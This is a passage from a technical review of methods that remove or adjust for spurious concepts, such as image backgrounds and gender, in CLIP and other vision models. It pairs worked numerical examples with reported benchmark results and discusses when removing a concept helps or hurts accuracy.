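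### What a linear probe can miss

Researchers often check an erasure with a linear probe, a classifier that tries to predict the concept from a weighted sum of the new features. In the invented dataset, erasing the direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves each picture at a position on one line. Waterbirds are at 0.2 on water and 1.4 on land, while landbirds are at −0.2 on land and −1.4 on water.

The average position is zero for both backgrounds, so a probe fitted by logistic regression gives the position no weight. But the four positions are all different, so a nonlinear probe could learn that 0.2 and −1.4 mean water and the other two mean land, and be right every time.

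Holstege and colleagues consider linear erasure sufficient when the next step is a linear layer that separates two classes, because such a layer can't use nonlinear information about the concept. Any nonlinear information that remains is a more serious problem if several layers follow, as they do in LLaVA.

The check also depends on the mix of pictures. If the four combinations were equally common, the average position would be −0.6 on water and 0.6 on land, so even a linear probe could detect the background. Holstege and colleagues similarly found in simulated data that LEACE prevented prediction of the concept's labels but left information about the underlying feature.

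A good erasure can fail the check too. Erasing (0, 1) leaves only the bird, but a probe could still guess the background correctly for 1,400 of the 1,600 pictures, because most waterbirds are on water. A method that keeps erasing until the probe fails has to damage the information about the bird. Testing the probe on pictures where bird and background are uncorrelated would avoid this problem.

### Showing the concept in example pictures

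JSE needs a concept label for each picture it learns from. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) instead define the concept with a separate set of pictures, some with it and some without, which can come from another dataset. For example, to remove stripes from a model that recognises digits, they used letters with and without stripes.

The method works during training, so it can't simply be applied to a model that is already trained. At several layers, it fits a linear probe to the example pictures and penalises the squared length of the probe's weight vector. If a layer contains no linear information about a concept such as stripes, the best weight vector has length zero.

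The researchers tested which layers to apply the penalty to, using digits on striped backgrounds where the angle of the stripes revealed the digit. Applying the penalty only near the output gave up to 98% accuracy on plain digits with two networks, but 84% with a third. Also applying it to the widest middle layer raised the third network's accuracy to about 98%. The researchers suspect that the concept mixes with other features when a wide layer feeds into a much narrower one.

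In tests on photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% to 83.9% on CelebA but fell from 85.5% to 68.2% on Waterbirds. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that the method removes "higher-level" concepts more easily than "lower-level" ones. But they count stripes as higher-level and the Waterbirds backgrounds as lower-level, which is hard to accept because a lake seems no simpler than a set of stripes.

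They also removed all pictures of blond men from the CelebA training set and tested on blond men, using a separate set of pictures of blond men only to choose settings. With ResNet-18, accuracy on blond men rose from 73.3% to 81.1%, and the lowest accuracy among the other groups rose from 74.7% to 85.0%. With ResNet-50, accuracy on blond men rose from 76.8% to 80.3%, but the lowest accuracy among the other groups fell from 80.8% to 77.9%. Accuracy on blond men varied by four to nine points between runs, so the gains are uncertain.

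### Describing the concept in words

With CLIP, a description of the concept can replace both labels and example pictures. LanCE, a 2025 method, describes in words the concepts that distinguish one domain from another, such as a drawing style, and penalises a classifier for relying on them.

For a linear classifier, this is closely related to erasure. If w is the list of weights for a class, the class's score is w·z plus a constant. Removing v from the weights has the same effect on the score as removing it from the features:

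> (w − (w·v)v)·z = w·(z − (z·v)v)

However, a penalty may not remove v completely, because the classifier can still rely partly on the concept if doing so reduces its training error by more than it increases the penalty. The result also depends on whether the descriptions cover the differences that matter on new pictures.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, also specify the concept in words, but their method needs no training. To find a direction for gender, they have a language model write variants of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", average CLIP's vectors for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The subtraction largely cancels what the sentences share, so the direction contains little of "doctor", which some earlier methods removed along with gender.

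The method then removes only part of the concept. Suppose a unit vector has a component of 0.6 along the gender direction and a component of 0.8 at right angles to it. Erasing the gender component completely and rescaling the result to length one gives a vector whose similarity to the original is 0.80, a loss of 0.20. Lian and colleagues' formula instead keeps a component of 0.24 along the gender direction, which gives a similarity of 0.92, a loss of 0.08.

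In general, the formula gives the point where the share of the concept that remains equals the share of the maximum loss, which is 40% in this example. This choice also limits how much the similarity between a picture and a sentence can change. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only these similarities, not accuracy on a task.

They compared their method with Orth-Proj, which erases completely but changes only the text vectors:

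| Measure | Original model | Orth-Proj | Partial erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond-hair recognition on CelebA (F1 score, higher is better) | 54.0 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gap between age and gender groups on CelebA (lower is better) | 25.1 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| Searches with the right COCO picture in the top five | 83.8% | 74.5% | 81.1% |
| Searches with the right Flickr30K picture in the top five | 91.0% | 84.4% | 90.4% |
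| Gender imbalance in Flickr30K search results (lower is better) | 20.3 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| Generated pictures that show the requested gender | 75.4% | 53.4% | 74.6% |

The last row comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses a text encoder. Someone who asks for a male doctor needs the model to keep information about gender, so complete erasure discards useful information. Partial erasure avoided most of this loss and reduced the imbalance for neutral prompts nearly as much as complete erasure did.

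On CelebA, though, the gap between groups shrank by only 1.5 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of partial erasure, because the new method changes image vectors as well as text vectors and finds the direction differently. Completely erasing the same direction from both would be a better control. These tests measure fairness and usefulness on existing datasets, so they don't show whether partial erasure helps when the mix of concepts changes.

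### Keeping what stays the same across environments

Someone who can't name the concept can look for whatever changes between environments. *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CLIP-ICM.

They first measured the problem on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animals photographed in different places. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features from three places averaged 60.2% accuracy in the fourth, while one trained on photos from the fourth place reached 83.0%. CLIP's features therefore contain useful information that a classifier trained elsewhere doesn't use. Some of the 83.0% could come from local shortcuts, such as a background where one species often appears.

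Further training of CLIP's image encoder raised accuracy in a new place from 33.9% to 63.6% for animals included in the training, but lowered it from 34.5% to 24.6% for animals that weren't.

CLIP-ICM assumes that two kinds of factor produce an image. Stable factors, such as an animal's shape, have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, such as the lighting, vary between environments. Song and colleagues show that, under the assumptions of their causal model, CLIP's features are a linear mixture of the two. They also prove that a linear map can recover the stable factors, given interventional data such as pictures of the same animal with only the lighting changed.

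For example, if brighter light changes a picture's features from (2, 1) to (2, 3), a map that keeps only the first number removes the effect of the lighting. CLIP-ICM estimates such a map and applies it to both picture and text vectors, so the model can still compare a picture with the names of categories that were absent from the training data. The method doesn't require retraining CLIP or labeling the unstable concept.

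Song and colleagues report better results than CLIP on several out-of-distribution datasets, including variants of ImageNet, although CLIP may have learned from similar images during pre-training. They also give a theoretical condition under which using only the stable factors lowers the error in a new environment. When the condition fails, erasing the varying factors may not help.

The choice of interventions matters as much as the mathematics. If every altered picture has different lighting but the same vegetation, the data provide no basis for removing vegetation. If the alterations also blur an animal's markings, the map may discard useful evidence. The removed concepts have no names, so these mistakes are harder to notice than when a concept is described in words, such as "sketch".

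### Subtracting the background's score

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, estimate the background separately for each picture. Their method needs only the names of the possible classes, with no background labels or further training.

The method uses a version of CLIP that divides a picture into small patches. It calculates each patch's contribution to the picture's final vector, then compares that contribution with the class names. Patches that match a class well count mostly as object, and the others count mostly as background. Weighted averages of the contributions give one vector for the object and another for the background.

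The method then subtracts a fraction of the background's score from the image's score for each class. Suppose an image of a landbird on a lake scores 30 for "waterbird" and 28 for "landbird", and the background alone scores 20 and 10. Subtracting half of the background's scores leaves 20 and 23, so the prediction changes to "landbird".

The method also combines the object vector with other backgrounds and averages the resulting scores. The backgrounds can come from scene photographs, other test pictures or written descriptions. Averaging over them resembles backdoor adjustment with equal weights, so the method isn't purely erasure.

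These results are for a medium-sized version of CLIP, with written descriptions as the backgrounds:

| Test pictures | CLIP | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| UrbanCars, usual combinations | 82.0% | 89.6% |
| UrbanCars, misleading background | 37.2% | 48.0% |
| UrbanCars, misleading object | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| COCO-GB, women | 85.6% | 91.8% |
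| COCO-GB, men | 91.8% | 91.0% |

The only loss in the table is 0.8 points for men in COCO-GB. On UrbanCars, accuracy rose by 10.8 points when the background was misleading and by 7.6 points for the usual combinations, where the background is helpful, so the method probably also improves recognition in general. With a misleading background, accuracy was still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

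Removing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy on some images. When Peng and colleagues tested TBD, an earlier method, on UrbanCars, it raised accuracy with misleading backgrounds to 50.8% but lowered accuracy on the usual combinations from 82.0% to 58.0%.

The results depend considerably on which backgrounds are used. On Waterbirds, backgrounds from other test pictures gave 82.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 67.1% for written descriptions, although average accuracy was four points lower. When Peng and colleagues used random vectors as backgrounds, average accuracy fell to 59.9%, below CLIP's original score.

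The method's weakness is its reliance on CLIP to separate object from background. If CLIP associates water strongly with "waterbird", it may treat a patch of lake as part of the object, and the subtraction won't remove it. The method also separates concepts by location, so it can separate a bird from the lake behind it but not "red" from "apple", because the same patches show both.

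## When does removal discard useful information?

Removing exactly the right concept can still lower a model's accuracy, because the concept may help predict the label in new images. In the invented dataset of zeros and ones, the ordinary classifier uses position and labels 90% of the training pictures correctly, while a classifier with position removed uses shape and labels 80% correctly. Which classifier does better on new pictures depends on how often position matches the digit in those pictures.

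| New pictures where position matches the digit | Accuracy following position | Accuracy following shape | Best rule using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 85% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

A weaker correlation does not by itself make removal worthwhile. At 85%, using position is still more accurate, and at 80% the two classifiers tie. They tie at 80% only because the shape reading is right 80% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, the ordinary classifier would already follow shape, and removing position would change none of its decisions.

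In the last row, the best rule reverses the old rule and labels everything on the left a "one". Position is as informative as it was in training, but using it requires knowing that the correlation has reversed.

The case for removal is clearest when the concept has become pure noise, as position has at 50%. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which isn't about images, proves this for squared error. If h is a model's prediction, h̄ is the same prediction averaged over the spurious feature, and E is the average over new cases, then:

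> E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is positive whenever the prediction varies with the spurious feature, so relying on that feature adds error. The proof requires the feature to add no information about the label y in the new data. The paper acknowledges that a feature often keeps some valid information about the label even when its relation to the label changes.

### Withholding earrings

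Removing a spurious feature can also hurt accuracy even when that feature adds no information beyond the other features. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows how this happens when a model has more features than training examples.

Suppose the correct answer is 2a + 2b, and a spurious feature s equals a + b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s = 1 and the answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the model picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, it gives a weight of 2 to a and 0 to b. With s, it gives a weight of 1 to a, 0 to b and 1 to s, so it predicts 2a + b. For a new case with a = 1 and b = 1, the correct answer is 4, but the model predicts 3 with s and only 2 without it.

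If s were a − b instead, the model with s would predict 1 and do worse. Whether s helps therefore depends on how it relates to the features that the training data left out. Khani and Liang prove that withholding s can raise or lower the error even when the data are balanced, so that s and the answer are independent in both the training and test data.

They then trained small networks to tell whether people in CelebA photographs were wearing lipstick, with a label for earrings as the spurious feature. For the last column of the table, the network with the earring label first labelled 50,000 more photographs, and a network without the earring label then learned from those photographs as well.

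| People in the photograph | Share of test photographs | With earring label | Without it | Without it, more photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

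Withholding the label lowered average accuracy by only one point, but accuracy fell 11 points for people wearing both lipstick and earrings and rose 26 points for people wearing only earrings. The extra photographs recovered most of the average loss and kept nearly all of the gain for the smallest group, so the trade-off between average accuracy and accuracy on rare groups can be milder than the digits suggest.

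This experiment is not quite a test of concept erasure, because the earring label was a separate input and the photographs still showed the earrings. The networks also learned from only 1,000 labelled photographs. In a similar experiment with pairs of digits, the gap between the two kinds of network shrank as Khani and Liang added training examples, so this particular drawback probably matters less for large datasets.

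Another of their results raises a greater concern about removing one concept at a time. When they also withheld a label for hair colour, the network relied more on earrings, and accuracy for people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. A confounder dictionary that covers only some shortcuts could have the same effect.

### Causal features or all features?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the broader idea that models should use only causes of the outcome. They used tabular data about people instead of images, with 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and voting. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

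They sorted each table's columns by what earlier research suggests about causes. For diabetes, they counted four of the 25 columns as clear causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, were arguable causes, because diabetes also changes how people live. They classed high blood pressure as an effect.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every column had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. Columns that clearly cause the outcome were often too weak to be useful, and in seven tasks the models that used only these causes mostly predicted the most common answer. In five tasks, the researchers could also identify effects of the outcome. Models trained only on these effects did no better than a constant guess in the familiar domain and sometimes very badly in the new one, but adding the effects to the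 causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

The main exception involved predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Dropping the column for the tested skill improved accuracy in the new domain, even though that skill is surely a cause of the result.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these results don't contradict causal theory. They looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many columns that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as race in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. The relation hardly changed for many non-causal columns. Some columns may have been wrongly labelled causal, or unmeasured confounders may have affected them.

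They also simulated an outcome y with one causal feature x and a set of non-causal features r:

> y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

The number s is the strength of the non-causal relation, with s = 1 in training. The model with all the features did better when s was still 1 in the test data, and the model with only x did better when s was −1. Machlanski and colleagues tested only these two values, but the formula also gives the errors at other values. If x and r are independent, the model with all the features is wrong by (1 − s) times b·r, and the model with only x is wrong by s times b·r. The two errors are equal in size at s = 0.5, so dropping r reduces the error only if the relation loses more than half its strength.

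This reply seems right about the theory, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. If experts who consult the research can't reliably pick the stable columns in a table, K-means clustering of image features is unlikely to do better. But Nastl and Hardt say their findings may not carry over to other kinds of data, and they mention photographs of wild animals as a promising case for causal methods. Waterbirds is more favourable to removal than most real data because its correlation was planted.

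### Telling the model about the background

Instead of removing the background, a method can identify it and take it into account. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does this in two steps, without training. CLIP first estimates how likely each context z is for the picture, for example "on land" or "on water". It then compares the classes within each context, and the method averages the results, weighting each context by P(z | picture), whereas backdoor adjustment would use P(z).

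The method can still reduce the influence of the background because it compares the classes within each context. For a landbird on a lake, CLIP compares the picture with "a photo of a landbird, on water" and "a photo of a waterbird, on water". Both descriptions mention water, so the lake should bias the prediction less towards the waterbird.

The calculation also leaves out how often each kind of bird appears on water. If we did the same for the digits, treating zeros and ones as equally common on each side, a circle would have a 0.80 probability of being a zero on both the left and the right. The ordinary classifier gives 0.97 and 0.31 because it also uses the counts for each side. "Conditioning on the context" can therefore mean using the correlation or cancelling it, and PerceptionCLIP is meant to cancel it.

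An and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP on Waterbirds, first with only land and water as contexts and then with a longer list that included places such as forests. Each cell gives the average accuracy, followed by the accuracy for the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

| Version of CLIP | No context | Land or water | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.5%, 16.1% | 88.8%, 16.1% | 90.3%, 35.7% |
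| ViT-B/32 | 87.3%, 47.3% | 89.8%, 66.1% | 78.6%, 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.3%, 26.8% | 83.0%, 16.1% | 85.8%, 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 90.6%, 44.6% | 86.4%, 44.9% | 87.7%, 61.1% |

For every version, the longer list raised accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy, so keeping the context doesn't avoid the trade-off. When the list contained only land and water, accuracy on the worst group fell by more than ten points for one version and rose by almost 19 for another. An and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the wording of the descriptions.

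On ImageNet, three kinds of context raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.8%. Averaging over 80 handwritten descriptions, an older technique, reached 68.3%. Some of the benefit may come from longer descriptions alone. On ImageNet pictures that had been altered, for instance by blurring them or turning them upside down, a correct description of the change raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average. A wrong description still raised it by 0.57 points, and a random string of characters by 0.64.

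The method also lets users rely less on CLIP's estimate of the context by making the weights more even. At the limit, every context gets the same weight, as in a backdoor adjustment with equally common strata. An and colleagues found that moderately evening out the weights usually worked slightly better than using CLIP's own.

### Relearning what the background means

If the meaning of position changes, a model could in principle learn its new meaning from the new pictures. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is sometimes possible without new labels. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), takes the features whose relation to the label stays the same and uses them to learn how the other features now relate to the label.

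Suppose that position matches the digit in only 10% of the new pictures, and that nobody has labelled them. The shape classifier can label them, with 20% of its labels wrong. On the left, where 10% of the digits are really zeros, it will call 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% of them zeros. Since we know how often the shape classifier is right for each digit, we can correct for its mistakes:

> P(zero | left) = (0.26 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10

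This is the true share, although the shape classifier made many errors. SFB then multiplies the odds from the two sources of evidence, with a correction if one label is more common overall. A circle has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of zero, and the left side now has odds of 1 to 9. The product is 4 to 9, so the classifier labels a circle on the left a "one". It is right for 90% of the new pictures, compared with 80% for shape alone.

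The correction works if the shape classifier's mistakes are equally common on both sides, as they are in this example. More generally, the stable and unstable features must be independent among cases with the same label in the same domain. The stable features must also predict the label better than chance, and the probabilities predicted from them must be accurate. Even a weak stable classifier is enough in theory, but a weaker one needs more unlabelled pictures.

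Eastwood and colleagues tested SFB on coloured digits. Shape gave the right label 75% of the time, while colour was a better guide in training but misleading in the test. Ordinary training reached 27.9% test accuracy. SFB's stable part reached 70.6% alone and 88.1% after relearning how colour relates to the label, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test pictures.

On PACS, relearning gave a smaller but consistent gain of 2.1 to 2.9 points for each of the four styles. Averaged over the styles, accuracy was 78.0% with ordinary training, 78.8% with SFB's stable part and 81.2% with the full method. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well once the researchers tuned them properly.

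SFB is the strongest argument against permanent removal, because it can gain from a concept even after the correlation reverses. But it needs a set of pictures from the new setting to adapt, so it can't help with the first picture from an unfamiliar camera. Eastwood and colleagues also say that the hardest part in practice may be obtaining a stable and well-calibrated classifier. Removing unstable features requires solving much the same problem.

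### Keeping some links between objects

In multi-label recognition, a model lists every object in a picture, and one object can be good evidence for another. *In Pursuit of Causal Label Correlations for Multi-label Image Recognition* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for keeping the helpful links and suppressing the others. If people, dogs and cats often appear together in training, a model may report a cat in a picture that shows only a person and a dog. But a person is a good reason to expect clothes, so that link is worth keeping.

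One method counts a link from one object (X) to another (Y) as causal if setting X to "present" makes Y more likely, or P(Y | do(X)) > P(Y). To estimate this, it groups image features from the training set into 80 clusters with K-means, treats the clusters as confounders, and applies the backdoor formula with the geometric-mean approximation. By this estimate, a person makes clothes and skis more likely and a cat less likely. The final score for each object averages this prediction with one based on the object's own features.

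The researchers tested the method on COCO-Stuff, separating images where an object appears with the things that usually accompany it from images where it appears without them. The scores are mean average precision. "Feature-split" is an earlier method that tries to separate an object's features from its context.

| Version | Without usual companions | With usual companions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21.9 | 65.5 |
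| Separate features for each object | 22.1 | 67.0 |
| Feature-split | 28.8 | 66.0 |
| Full method with random vectors | 22.1 | 66.3 |
| Full method | 29.7 | 69.6 |

Chen and colleagues argue that removing context loses useful evidence. Feature-split, which removes context, scores 3.6 points lower than their method when the usual companions are present, but slightly higher than the ordinary network. Removing context therefore did not visibly lower the score compared with ordinary training. The full method also improved scores on a different collection of photographs, though by less. When it was trained on MS COCO and tested on NUS-WIDE, the score rose from 81.1 to 83.2. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 77.1 to 80.2.

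As in emotion recognition, the results with random vectors show that the contents of the clusters matter, but they don't show that the method's causal explanation is right. A person does not cause skis to exist, yet the link between them is useful in a collection with many winter photographs and would mislead a model used at the beach. Chen and colleagues assume that causal links are stable, but their experiments measure only whether the whole system performs better. They also acknowledge that nobody can determine what each cluster means.

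### When a lower average is acceptable

Advocates of removal often care more about the worst case than the average, so they can accept all of this and still prefer removal. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and Turner (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that when an adversary may choose the new task, the best policy is to use only features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across tasks. They also give examples in which the tasks differ so much that this policy performs better on average too. Khani and Liang prove a similar result for their linear models: if someone can change the spurious feature at will, the model that uses it always has the larger worst-case error.

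*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) takes the same view. It derives a rule for the worst case from a broader category, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. The rule is to discard every feature unrelated to that category and use as many different related ones as possible, so that the model depends less on any single feature. But the proof assumes that the correlation vanishes in the test data, as in the 50% row for the digits, an assumption that already favours removal.

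A worst-case policy makes most sense when nobody can predict how the data will change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider unforeseen differences between training and test data normal in real prediction problems. For the digits, suppose there is some chance that position keeps matching 90% of the time, and that otherwise it matches only 10% of the time. Following position has the higher expected accuracy only if the chance of no change is above 87.5%. Even then, following position could be right for only 10% of the pictures.

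Removal can pay without any change in the data if errors on rare pictures cost more. Following position gets every unusual picture wrong, meaning every zero on the right and every one on the left. Following shape gets 20% of all pictures wrong, whichever side they are on. If q is the share of pictures where position matches the digit, and an error on an unusual picture costs c times as much as one on a usual picture, following shape is cheaper when:

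> c > q / (4(1 − q))

At the training value of 90%, the ratio c has to exceed 2.25. A ratio that high is plausible in medicine, where missing an unusual case can do far more harm than a false alarm, but unlikely in sorting holiday photographs.

### What a practitioner would have to know

The first step is to check whether the model relies on the correlation. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a direct test using real photographs that contain the suspected feature but not the object. If a classifier still predicts the object, the feature is harmful. This test works for a single trained model and doesn't require a causal graph, but it doesn't measure how often such photographs will occur in use.

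Stability is harder to establish. Data from several places or periods can show which correlations have changed, and knowledge of how people collected the pictures can suggest which ones will change next. The link between sea turtles and blue water should hold when the camera changes, but not in photographs of nesting beaches. Labeling the feature as causal is a poor substitute for this evidence, as the tables of personal data showed.

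The practitioner also has to know how well the model would perform without the concept, and whether the tool removes only that concept. *GRIT* (2025), which estimates unstable directions from pairs of images, requires pairs that cover the directions that matter and are precise enough to leave stable, predictive directions alone. Pairs that differ only in background would provide no information about a misleading object beside a car, while pairs that also differ in the car could lead the method to remove some information about the car.

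If the new setting will supply unlabelled pictures, relearning may be better than removal. If it won't, but someone can name the likely contexts, conditioning on them is easy to try, provided there are enough labelled examples of the rare combinations to detect a loss.

Whoever will use the predictions has to judge how much harm each kind of error does. For example, a chest X-ray model may have learned to associate one hospital's scanner with pneumonia. Removing all traces of the scanner might help the model find pneumonia in patients from other hospitals but cause more mistakes at the hospital where the association holds. To decide whether to remove them, the people responsible would also need the number of patients in each group and the change in missed cases and false alarms for each.
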